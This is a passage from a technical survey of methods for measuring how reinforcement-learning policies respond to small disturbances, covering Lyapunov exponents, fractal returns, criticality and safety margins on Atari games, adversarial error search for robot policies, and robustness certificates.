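A short formula explains the connection. Let the cost be the squared distance from the goal $g$ after $N$ steps. Its rate of change with the starting position is

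$$\nabla \lVert \Phi(s) - g \rVert^2 = 2\,\bigl(\Phi(s) - g\bigr)^{\mathsf T} J(s).$$

The cost's rate of change contains the same Jacobian as the FTLE, so the cost can change quickly where runs separate quickly. It also contains the remaining distance to the goal. If a run ends exactly at the goal, the rate of change is zero, however large the Jacobian is.

A policy with more ridges is not necessarily worse. When Krishna and colleagues let their vehicles plan further ahead, the policies made better use of the current, and the ridges had more branches. Some ridges lay where a policy switched abruptly from one direction to another. A tester can use ridges to look for decisions that a small error could reverse, but must still check what happens on each side.

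### When a ridge is not a barrier

Suppose two robots drive side by side along a wall, and the one nearer the wall is slower. After 20 steps they are 9 cells apart along the wall, but each is still in its own lane. Fluid dynamicists call this kind of separation *shear*. The FTLE is about 0.11, the same as if the robots had swerved to opposite sides of an obstacle.

Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection*, point out that a ridge may mark a repelling surface or just strong shear. They compared twelve detection methods on three flows, including Jupiter's winds as filmed by the Cassini spacecraft. The methods often disagreed about where coherent structures were, and even some with a sound mathematical basis produced false positives and false negatives.

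Allshouse and Peacock tried to sort ridges according to whether the fluid moves away from the ridge, shears beside it or stretches along it. They caution that a ridge may not be a barrier, and may exist only because the fluid on it later passes an important feature elsewhere.

*Attracting Lagrangian Coherent Structures on Riemannian manifolds* (2013) shows that structures which strongly attract their surroundings also have a high finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) when time runs forward. A high FTLE beside an obstacle therefore does not establish that runs move away from it.

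Ridges can also miss real structures. *Do Finite-Size Lyapunov Exponents Detect Coherent Structures?* (2013) recommends extra checks to remove false ridges and more advanced methods to find the structures that ridges miss. One such method, from *A variational theory of hyperbolic Lagrangian Coherent Structures*, defines the structures directly as the surfaces that repel or attract their surroundings more strongly than any nearby surface does.

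### Mean Boundary Repulsion

Nasir and Zenati turned the idea of a barrier into a safety score. Let $\partial O$ be the set of safe cells that share a side with an unsafe cell. *Mean Boundary Repulsion* (MBR) is the average FTLE over these cells:

$$\text{MBR} = \frac{1}{|\partial O|} \sum_{s \in \partial O} \text{FTLE}(s).$$

They expect a safe policy to create strong repelling ridges around the obstacles. They interpret a high MBR as "a wide margin of safety" and a low one as a sign that small disturbances near an obstacle are dangerous.

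If the policy steers runs around an obstacle in opposite directions, neighbouring runs separate quickly and the FTLE is high. But the score measures how fast runs separate from each other, and runs can move away from an obstacle without separating. If a policy drives every agent beside a long straight wall five cells straight out, the agents stay one cell apart, so the MBR is zero even though all of them avoid the wall.

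A high FTLE also means that a small error has a large effect, which is usually a sign of fragility. Nasir and Zenati treat it as one elsewhere in the paper, where they derive a stability guarantee from low values. Whether the effect is dangerous depends on where the two runs go, which the average does not show.

If a perfect policy brings every run to the same goal cell within the horizon and keeps it there, all the endpoints are identical. Both columns of $J$ are then zero, and the published pseudocode leaves every FTLE at zero.

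Repairing a fault can even lower the FTLE. The lava-floor policy that gets stuck in the bottom row reaches the goal from everywhere else. For each of the three cells directly below the pool, a run from the right-hand neighbour reaches the goal, while a run from the lower neighbour gets stuck. With a horizon of 20 steps, these cells have FTLEs between 0.064 and 0.075. Repairing the policy so that it also reaches the goal from the bottom row lowers all three values to zero.

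The pseudocode also leaves the FTLE undefined for five of the eight cells that the score averages. It records endpoints only for cells outside the obstacles, but the next step uses the endpoints of each cell's right-hand and lower neighbours. Of the eight cells, all of which border the lava pool, four have lava to the right or below. A fifth, the goal, has no right-hand neighbour because it is at the edge of the grid. The program that produced the published scores may handle these cells in some way that the pseudocode does not show.

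If the program treated an agent in an obstacle cell as staying there, a neighbouring safe cell whose run ends 9 cells from that obstacle would get an FTLE of about 0.11 after 20 steps. This is closer to what the name "repulsion" suggests, since it shows that the agent moved away. But the value depends mainly on how far the goal is from the obstacle, and an agent that passed close to another obstacle on the way would get the same score as one that stayed far from it.

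A tester can check for danger near an obstacle more directly by starting a run from every cell that borders it, counting how many runs enter the obstacle, and recording how close the others come to any obstacle after leaving their starting cells.

### Long-run exponents of trained policies

The FTLE covers a fixed window. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is its long-run counterpart. If $\delta_0$ is the initial distance between two runs and $\delta_t$ the distance after $t$ steps, it is

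$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\ \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}$$

for an error in the fastest-growing direction. A positive value means that even the smallest error grows exponentially.

A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has state variables, one for each independent direction of error. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby runs separate exponentially yet remain within a limited region, which is called *chaos*. Predicting such a system far ahead would require knowing its starting state exactly.

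Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies on seven simulated control tasks. In the three simpler tasks, the policy moves a point to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, it makes a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, or a cheetah-like robot run. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. All three algorithms learn from stored experience, but Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on runs that the model predicts.

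Their method follows several slightly altered copies of a run:

1. Choose a starting state and make one copy for each state variable, each at a distance of 0.0001 in its own direction.
2. Run the policy for 10 steps and measure how much each distance has grown or shrunk.
3. Shrink or stretch the distances back to their original size and make the directions perpendicular again, since otherwise they would all turn towards the fastest-growing one.
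4. Repeat until the run has lasted 1,000 steps, then average the logarithms of the growth factors.

The researchers did this from 20 starting states. Rescaling solves the problem in the earlier example, where the FTLE fell because the step count kept rising after the two runs had moved as far apart as they could.

In the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so small errors died out, while Dreamer V3 produced weak chaos. In the four walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. A controller that took no action had an exponent of zero in every task, which suggests that the trained policies caused the divergence, although this controller also did not walk.

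In one test, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting states that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. Both the policy and the simulator were deterministic. The runs diverged clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely.

An exponent also gives a rough time limit for prediction. An error of size $\varepsilon$ reaches size 1 after about

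$$t = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda}$$

steps. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, $\lambda$ was 0.1614, so an error of 0.0001 takes about 57 steps. This assumes that the unit is one environment step, which fits both the method and the walker that diverged after about 50. The figure is approximate, because growth is no longer exponential once the error becomes large.

Better sensors help little at this rate, because making the initial error ten times smaller delays the divergence by only ln(10)/0.1614, or about 14 steps.

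### How separation makes the return fractal

Fast separation affects the return only if it outpaces discounting. A small initial difference $\delta$ grows roughly as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, while the weight of each reward shrinks as $\gamma^t$. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) proved in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that the critical value of $\lambda$ is $-\ln\gamma$, under conditions that include smooth enough rewards and motion.

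Below this value, the return changes at most in proportion to a small change in the starting state. Above it, their bound on the change is much weaker:

$$|V(s') - V(s)| \le C\,\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1,$$

where $V$ is the return from a state and $C$ is a constant.

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the discounting that accumulates before the two runs have completely separated, at about $t = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$. Until then, they collect similar rewards. Afterwards, their rewards can differ by any amount within the possible range, but discounting has reduced the weight of those rewards to $\gamma^t$, which equals $\delta^{\alpha}$.

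With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critical value is about 0.01, and the walker's 0.1614 is sixteen times as large, so $\alpha \approx 0.062$. Making the starting error ten times smaller therefore reduces the bound by only 13 per cent, and halving the bound would take a starting error nearly 70,000 times smaller.

Wang and colleagues give a simple example in which the bound cannot be improved. An agent moves on a line from −1 to 1, and the penalty at each step is the agent's distance from the centre. The policy multiplies the agent's position by a fixed number greater than 1, until the agent reaches an end of the line. If that number is 1.2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts exactly at the centre stays there and receives no penalty. One that starts 0.0001 away reaches the end after 51 steps and receives a total penalty of about 63, out of a possible 100. Starting ten times closer only reduces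 the total to about 56. This system isn't chaotic, so a positive exponent can also come from a single unstable balance point.

The return can also depend this sharply on the policy's parameters. A graph of return against parameters may then be *fractal*, with jagged detail at every scale, and have no slope for training to follow. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) restates the result and notes that the exponent is typically positive in many continuous control tasks.

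To test for this, Wang and colleagues changed a policy's parameters by small random amounts and measured how the variance of the return grew with the size of the changes. A smooth return gives a slope of about 2 on a logarithmic plot, and the slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.43. The curves for the acrobot and a one-legged hopping robot grew more jagged as $\gamma$ was raised towards 0.99. The tests used small networks with random parameters, so they apply more to the start of training than to finished policies.

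The theorem gives an upper bound on the change in return, and the actual change can be much smaller. If every step earns the same reward, the return is smooth no matter how chaotic the motion is. The fractal result is also about endless runs. In a run of limited length with smooth dynamics, the return has a slope, though it can be extremely steep.

### Training policies to separate more slowly

Young and Pugeault modified Dreamer V3 to discourage divergence. The learned model generates three possible futures from the same state, and training penalises the policy according to how much they differ. This penalty stands in for the Lyapunov exponent, and how well it works depends on how accurately the model predicts.

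The table shows the average reward (out of 1,000) and the maximal Lyapunov exponent, with and without the penalty. The last column shows the result of the growth formula for an initial error of 0.0001.

| Task | Reward, without → with | Exponent, without → with | Steps to reach size 1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never |
| Cartpole balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
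| Cartpole swing-up | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker, stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker, walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker, run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah, run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. In the walking task, the penalty delayed the divergence by about nine steps. Rewards rose in four tasks and fell in three. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three trained policies per task.

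The researchers then added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The penalty improved rewards under noise in four and made little difference in the other two. But these gains did not match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent dropped the most of the six, yet its rewards under noise were similar with and without the penalty. The cartpole swing-up became more resistant to noise even though its exponent rose. A tester concerned about sensor noise should therefore test with it rather than rely on the exponent alone.

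#### Following a good run

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace the chaos to what the reward leaves out. The reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. The policy has no reason to control the arms and legs beyond what this requires, and small errors there can grow. Their remedy has three stages:

1. Train a policy on the ordinary reward.
2. Run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest total reward as a reference.
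3. Continue training with a new reward for staying close to the reference run and moving along it at the right pace.

To calculate the new reward, the program finds the point on the reference run nearest to the current observation and takes the point after it as the target. If the next observation is at distance $d$ from the target, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1}.$$

The researchers set $\kappa$ to about 2.4, so the reward is 1 at the target and falls to one half at a distance of about 0.42. The reward depends on everything the policy observes, so drifting limbs now lower it.

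The researchers applied this method to policies trained with SAC and with PPO, which learns only from runs of the current policy. The table gives the maximal Lyapunov exponents.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker, walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker, run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
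| Humanoid, stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The improvement is large for SAC. On the humanoid walking task, an error of 0.0001 would grow to size 1 in about 48 steps without GIFT and about 2,700 steps with it, which is longer than the 1,000-step run. Rewards stayed about the same or rose. SAC's humanoid rewards rose by an average of 9 per cent, mostly because of the running task, where results varied widely between training runs. In one recorded run, the original SAC humanoid fell over, while the retrained one stayed upright from the same start.

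Young and Pugeault claim that the exponent fell by about a factor of ten for both algorithms, but their figures for PPO do not support this. PPO's exponent fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 in five tasks and rose in the sixth. PPO had also hardly learned the humanoid tasks before retraining. Its average reward for walking was 27.6, compared with 919.6 for SAC, and fell to 3.7 after retraining.

Those PPO policies also show that a low exponent is not evidence of competence. On the walking task, the original PPO humanoid had an exponent of 0.0117 and the SAC humanoid had one of 0.1918, but only the SAC humanoid could walk.

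With GIFT, a robot may also fail to converge to the reference run if it starts in a very different position, and the reference run itself may pass through states that are hard to control. If the observations omit part of the state, GIFT's reward cannot penalise drift in that part. This reward is a proxy that replaces the task's own reward in the final stage of training, so the finished policy still needs to be scored on the true objective.

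### When divergence does no harm

Suppose a robot walks with a regular stride, and a small push at the start determines which foot goes first. Two copies of the robot may then walk half a stride out of phase for the rest of the run. Their joint angles differ greatly, so the FTLE over a short window can be high even though both walk equally well.

Once the robot has settled into its stride, a small push shifts its timing by a small amount that neither grows nor shrinks. This shift corresponds to a long-run exponent of zero, so a positive exponent means that small differences in the motion itself keep growing.

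Nearby runs can separate without harming performance. When Dreamer V3 balanced the pole in Young and Pugeault's first study, nearby runs diverged but kept circling within a region of high reward, and the average reward was 978.6. The researchers also calculated a Lyapunov exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms in the three simple tasks, so the rewards converged even where the states did not. In the walking and running tasks, the exponent was positive, and a tiny change in the starting state could greatly reduce the total reward of a policy that did well on average.

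Chaotic runs can also have stable averages. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, $s_{t+1} = m\,s_t(1-s_t)$. At $m = 4$ its exponent is ln 2, so two runs that start 0.0001 apart are unrelated after about 13 steps. Over a long time, however, almost all runs have the same distribution between 0 and 1, with more time spent near the ends than in the middle and an average of 0.5. The divergence would not affect a task that depends only on such an average. The stable average gives no such assurance if reaching a particular state once, as in a fall, ends the run.

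To check whether divergence is harmful, a tester can start many slightly altered copies of the same run and record safety measures such as the lowest height of the torso or the closest approach to an obstacle. If 300 copies with random errors of a realistic size all stay upright, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that such errors cause a fall in less than 1 per cent of runs from that starting state, even if no two copies end in the same posture.

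## Counting the wrong actions a policy can absorb

An agent can choose the wrong action even without an outside disturbance, and how much this matters depends on when it happens. In the video game Pong, a wrong paddle move does no harm while the ball is far away, but it can lose a point when the ball is about to arrive. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods et al., 2023) proposes replacing the policy's actions with random ones and counting how many it takes to do serious damage. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods et al., 2024) gives the full method and more experiments.

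### The expected cost of random actions

The *true criticality* of a moment $t$ is the expected loss of return if the agent takes $n$ random actions in a row, starting at $t$, and then goes back to its policy:

$$c(t, n; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma].$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted sum of rewards from $t$ onward. The perturbed policy $\pi'(t,n)$ chooses uniformly at random among all actions for $n$ steps and otherwise follows $\pi$. A random action can match the one $\pi$ would have taken, so with four possible actions, about one in four random actions is not a mistake.

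On the lava floor, when an agent on the short route reaches the first cell above the pool, it will collect 46 more points, without discounting. If only its next action is random, it collects 46 if it moves right, 44 if it moves up or left, and −51 if it moves down into the lava. The average is 20.75, so the criticality is 25.25. On the wide route, an agent one row higher can expect 45 points, and no single action is fatal. If the policy returns to the top row after a step down, the criticality is 1.25 for one random action and about 8.2 for two.

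The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions that keeps the criticality within a chosen tolerance $\zeta$, provided every smaller number does too:

$$s(t, \zeta; \pi) = \max\,\{\, n : c(t, n'; \pi) \le \zeta \text{ for all } n' \le n \,\}.$$

With a tolerance of 5 points, the margin is 0 on the short route and 1 on the wide one.

The tolerance applies to the average loss, so a single run can lose much more. With a tolerance of 10, the margin on the wide route is at least 2, but two random actions are both steps down one time in sixteen, and that run ends in the lava and loses 97 points. An operator who cannot accept a single disaster should also count disasters in the replays used to average the return.

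Grushin and colleagues considered several other definitions. Replacing the policy's action with the one it rates worst can miss danger, because the policy may be wrong about which action is worst. Comparing the policy with an optimal one would require finding an optimal policy first. They also rejected the variance of the return under random actions, which can be higher even when random actions do less harm. Suppose there are 21 actions, and the policy's choice earns 100 while every other earns −100. A random action then lowers the return by about 190 points on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action lowers the return by only 100 points on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

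### Replaying from a saved state

With four possible actions, there are more than 4 billion sequences of 16 actions, so the method samples them:

1. Run the policy to step $t$ and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue for $h$ steps and record the discounted return.
3. Reload the saved state, take $n$ random actions, follow the policy for the rest of the $h$ steps, and record the return again.
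4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions until the average is precise enough, then subtract it from the return in step 2.

If the environment involves chance, the tester also needs to repeat step 2. If the simulator is deterministic but cannot save a state mid-run, the tester can restart it and replay the recorded actions up to step $t$. The method fails if the tester can neither save the state nor recreate it by replay.

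The horizon $h$ keeps the replays short. If random actions lower the expected reward by the same amount at every later step, the part of the loss beyond the horizon is $\gamma^h$ of the whole. To keep that part below a chosen error $\epsilon$, the tester needs

$$h = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, limiting the error to 5 per cent requires 299 steps. The researchers allowed only 1 per cent and used 459. The assumption matters when the reward comes late. If a delivery robot earns its whole reward on arrival, after 400 steps, a 299-step horizon will show no loss even if random actions make the robot miss the delivery.

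The number of trials $N$ depends on how much the loss varies between them. The researchers ran at least ten trials, then stopped as soon as

$$\frac{t_\alpha\, \sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \le 0.2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses so far and $t_\alpha$ is about 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and large $N$. A standard deviation of 1 point requires about 96 trials, and one of 5 points about 2,400.

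This rule assumes the losses follow a normal distribution, and it can end the trials too early when disasters are rare. If the first ten trials all have zero loss, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the trials end. A higher minimum number of trials would reduce this risk.

### A fast substitute

These replays take too long to run while an agent is operating, so Grushin and colleagues pair true criticality with a *proxy criticality*, a number that a program can calculate immediately from what the agent observes. It is unrelated to the proxy reward. For an agent that estimates the future return of each action, they used the gap between its highest and lowest estimates. For an agent that assigns each action a probability, they used the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities.

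A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters, but it can be misleading. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the same gap between estimated returns in a small version of Pac-Man. The gap was largest when Pac-Man was right beside the food, since eating it is much better than moving away. But one would not expect Pac-Man to need guidance there.

Researchers often test such scores by disturbing the agent where the score is highest. *RICE* (2024) finds the stretch of a run with the highest average score, randomises the actions there and measures how much the reward changes. This can expose false alarms, but it cannot find dangerous moments with low scores. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the reverse test, in which researchers disturb whatever scores low and check that performance hardly changes. Replays from a saved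 state give a true criticality to compare with the score at any moment, whether the score is high or low.

### From the gap to a safety margin

The link between the gap and the margin comes from data collected before the agent goes into operation:

1. Choose one moment from each of many test runs. Record the gap at that moment, and estimate the true criticality by replay for several values of $n$.
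2. For each $n$, plot true criticality against the gap and replace every point with a small bell-shaped hill. The sum of the hills is a *kernel density estimate*, a smooth picture of how common each combination is.
3. At each value of the gap, find the level of criticality that 95 per cent of the density lies below.
4. Where this 95th percentile falls as the gap grows, raise it to its previous level.
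5. Store the percentiles for all the values of $n$ in a lookup table.

Most moments in a game have a small gap, so random selection would yield few large gaps. The researchers chose half of the moments at random. For the other half, they picked the moment in each run whose gap was furthest from any gap they had already picked this way.

The following table uses invented values. Each entry in the middle columns is the 95th percentile of the expected loss of return.

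| Gap | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | Margin at tolerance 0.5 | Margin at tolerance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent's current gap is 3 and the operator will accept an expected loss of 1 point. The entries for one and two random actions are within the tolerance and the entry for four is not, so the margin is 2. In operation, the program only calculates the gap and looks up the row.

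About 95 per cent of moments with a gap of 3 have an expected loss of at most 0.6 after two random actions. The other 5 per cent have a higher expected loss, for which the table gives no upper limit.

A table can also be wrong because it covers only some values of $n$. Grushin and colleagues give an example in which the tester tries only $n$ = 1, 2 and 4. If the criticality is within the tolerance for one, two and three random actions but not for four, the table gives a cautious margin of 2 when the true margin is 3. But if the criticality exceeds the tolerance at three actions and is back within it at four, the table gives a margin of 4 when the true margin is 2.

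More random actions would normally do more harm, but one Pong agent was an exception. Its 95th percentile was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16. The researchers found that a burst of random actions could disorient this agent for some time, so that it lost a second point after the burst had ended. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. Testing every number from 1 to 32 would remove the gaps, but would require estimates for 32 values of $n$ instead of the six they used.

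### Tests on Pong and Beamrider

The researchers tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. In Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. For each game they trained one agent with APE-X, which estimates the return of each action, and one with A3C, which assigns each action a probability. The Pong agents won by an average of 20 to 21 points, out of a possible 21. The Beamrider agents played only at an intermediate level.

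For each agent they collected 1,000 data points, with $n$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Collection took about a week on one desktop computer, after which a table took only seconds to produce. They discarded the 5 per cent of points with the largest gaps because the data there were sparse and noisy. The table therefore has no entries for the largest gaps, and it would be prudent to treat their margin as zero.

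The relationship between the gap and true criticality was weak and noisy. For the A3C agent on Beamrider, a single random action had little effect unless the gap was above 5. A gap of 5 means that the agent's most probable action was about 150 times as probable as its least probable one. Sixteen random actions had a noticeable effect even at a gap of 1. On Pong, gaps between 4 and 8 seemed to understate true criticality for the A3C agent. The margins still tended to shrink as the gap grew.

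To check the percentiles, the researchers recalculated them from 800 of the data points, again without the largest gaps, and tested them on the other 200. If the percentiles are right, about 95 per cent of the held-out points should lie on or below the curve. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and $n$, the share ranged from 93 to 100 per cent and was at least 95 per cent in 18. With 200 points, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the shortfalls.

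This check averages over all sizes of gap, so it could miss an error confined to large gaps, where a wrong margin matters most. The researchers used a rough formula to calculate that true coverage at a particular gap could be 8 to 10 points below 95 per cent. They did not consider the formula reliable and gave more weight to the held-out data.

They also recorded the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed, in 100 runs of Beamrider. The table shows the averages.

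| Agent | Tolerance | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margin was already far below its usual level, while the APE-X agent's margin was close to normal and fell only in the last two steps.

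### What the 47 per cent figure implies

In the 2024 paper, the researchers looked at the gap just before each of the A3C agent's losses on Beamrider. In 47 per cent of cases, it was among the largest 5 per cent of all gaps. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22 per cent. The paper's best-known result is that the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins contain 47 per cent of the A3C agent's losses. This is close to what the researchers measured but not identical, because a larger gap generally, but not always, means a smaller margin.

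If the gap were unrelated to losses, about 5 per cent of losses would fall in that group. The warning signal is therefore about nine times better than chance for one agent and four times better for the other. An analyst who wants to know why an agent lost could reasonably start with the moments with the largest gaps.

The paper also suggests that supervising only these 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the losses. The experiment did not test this, since nobody took over from the agent. A supervisor would need to know a better action, and the ship would still have to be able to escape. The supervisor would also have very little time to act. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so if each step lasts four frames, four steps take about a quarter of a second. A slower system such as a delivery truck may leave more time, but nobody has measured how early the warning would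 come there.

Most warnings would also be false alarms. Suppose each of 100 runs lasts 2,000 steps and ends in a loss. The signal would flag 10,000 of the 200,000 steps, and only 47 of those would come just before a loss.

The 47 per cent figure is not an upper limit on what oversight could achieve either, because a loss with no warning at the last step may have had one earlier, when there was still time to act. Measuring the benefit would require an experiment in which supervisors intervene, with a comparison group who watch an equal number of randomly chosen moments.

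### When the policy itself is wrong

True criticality compares random actions with the policy's own actions, so it can be low when the policy is about to fail anyway. On the lava floor, the policy that gets stuck in the bottom row has a return of −100 from the left-hand corner. One random action has a one in four chance of moving the agent up and out of the row, which raises the average return to −64. The criticality is therefore −36, which is within any tolerance of zero or more.

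This affects the Beamrider result, because the agent's own actions led to its ship being destroyed. Grushin and colleagues recognise the problem, but argue that the gap can still be large then because the agent learned its estimates from similar situations in which the choice mattered. The low margins before a loss are consistent with that, but they depend on the substitute reflecting a danger that true criticality does not capture. The gap may also be small if a policy has never learned that a choice matters.

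### Other limits of the margin

The margin is based on loss of return, so it is only as reliable as the reward. If the proxy reward does not penalize walking beside the lava, random actions that take the agent there will appear harmless. If the simulator can compute the true objective, the tester can score the same replays on that instead.

Random actions are also milder than many real faults. On the wide route, two random actions lead into the lava one time in sixteen, but a control stuck on "down" leads there every time. Random errors often cancel out, as when a step left follows a step right, while repeated errors add up. The margin also covers only a single burst of errors, so an operator cannot use it to predict what happens if the agent makes one mistake in every hundred steps throughout a run.

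A poor substitute makes the margins too small. If the gap is often low at dangerous moments, the 95th percentile for low gaps rises, so safe moments get small margins too. If the gap contains no information at all, every moment gets the same margin, which would still hold about 95 per cent of the time but would not help anyone decide when to pay attention.

All of this applies only when the agent meets situations like those in the test runs. Grushin and colleagues leave the transfer from simulator to the real world for future work, along with deliberate attacks that disturb the agent's observations.

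### Small errors in continuous actions

A robot arm does not choose from a short list of actions. It sets a position or speed for each joint, and a uniformly random command could be far larger than any error it would make in practice. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, instead measured the harm of the worst small error. They studied policies that learn by imitating a human expert's demonstrations. If $a_E$ is the expert's action in state $s$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest error allowed in each part of the action, the criticality of the state is

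$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar Q(s,\, a_E + \delta) - \bar Q(s,\, a_E),$$

where $\bar Q$ is a learned estimate that rises as failure becomes more likely. A second network, the attacker, learns which small errors cause the most failures and supplies $\delta$.

The researchers then disturbed a policy only at the steps with the highest scores. For comparison, they also used the attacker at randomly chosen steps, and random noise of the same maximum size at the highest-scoring steps. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate dropped in each case.

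| Task | Steps disturbed | Attacker, high scores | Attacker, random steps | Noise, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Turning a tap | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Inserting a peg | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Hammering a nail | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

Each condition had only 100 runs, so a difference of 7 points on one task could be due to chance. But the order is the same on three of the four tasks, and on all four the attacker did far more harm than random noise at the same kind of step. A tester using only random noise would have concluded that these steps were safe.

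When the researchers added random noise of the same size at every step of the cube-stacking task, success fell from 72 to 24 per cent. A policy that tolerates such noise at a few critical moments may therefore still fail when the noise is constant.

This method also removes the need to save and reload states. On a real robot arm, the attacker learned from 50 runs of stacking cubes and 150 runs of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Those runs involved making the robot fail on purpose, which would be unacceptable for a vehicle on a public road. The score also depends on how well the attacker and $\bar Q$ are trained. With versions from halfway through training, attacks at high-scoring steps did no more harm than attacks at random steps on three of the four simulated tasks.

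### Confidence and disagreement as warning signs

Other researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation. In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 possible actions from a robot policy and measured how much the policy's internal representations of them differed. To test this score, they saved 500 simulator states, tried several sampled actions from each, and estimated the chance of success after each action. They defined a state's true importance as the difference between the best action's chance of success and the average. The rank correlation between this importance and their score was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A score that weak can help choose training examples, which was its purpose, but a safety margin based on it would have to be conservative.

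*CARL* (2025) treats a state as critical when the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities is high, meaning that probability is spread across several actions. It trains the agent only on actions from these states.

Treating high entropy as the sign of a critical moment is nearly the reverse of using the log-probability gap, as Grushin and colleagues did for A3C. Suppose a policy gives one of four actions a probability of 0.997 and each of the others 0.001. The gap is about 6.9 and the entropy is close to zero, so the moment counts as critical by the gap but not by entropy. If all four actions have a probability of 0.25, the gap is zero and the entropy is at its maximum, so the moment counts as critical only by entropy. Both measures can be useful, since a confident agent may have learned that only one action is safe, and an undecided agent may be about to choose badly. Anyone applying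 either measure to a new agent should first check it against replays of that agent.

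## Certifying how large a disturbance a policy tolerates

An operator may need to know that no error below a certain size can make the policy fail, even one that comes at the worst moment and in the worst direction. This requires a proof, called a *certificate*, about a mathematical model of the policy and its environment.

Let $\epsilon^*$ be the largest size for which the policy survives every disturbance up to that size. If an attacker finds a disturbance of size 0.08 that makes the policy fail, $\epsilon^*$ must be below 0.08. If someone proves that the policy survives everything up to 0.03, then

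$$0.03 \le \epsilon^* < 0.08.$$

Nobody knows whether the policy is safe against disturbances between the two limits. A better proof can raise the lower limit and a better attack can lower the upper one, but a failed attack changes neither.

### Errors in what the policy observes

Suppose an attacker can change the policy's observations but not the environment. The policy then chooses its action from a false state $\nu(s)$, while the environment carries on from the true state $s$. The worst-case return is

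$$J_\epsilon(\pi) = \min_{\nu}\, J(\pi \circ \nu), \qquad \lVert \nu(s) - s \rVert \le \epsilon \text{ for every } s,$$

and the policy tolerates errors of size $\epsilon$ if $J_\epsilon(\pi)$ stays above a limit that the operator sets.

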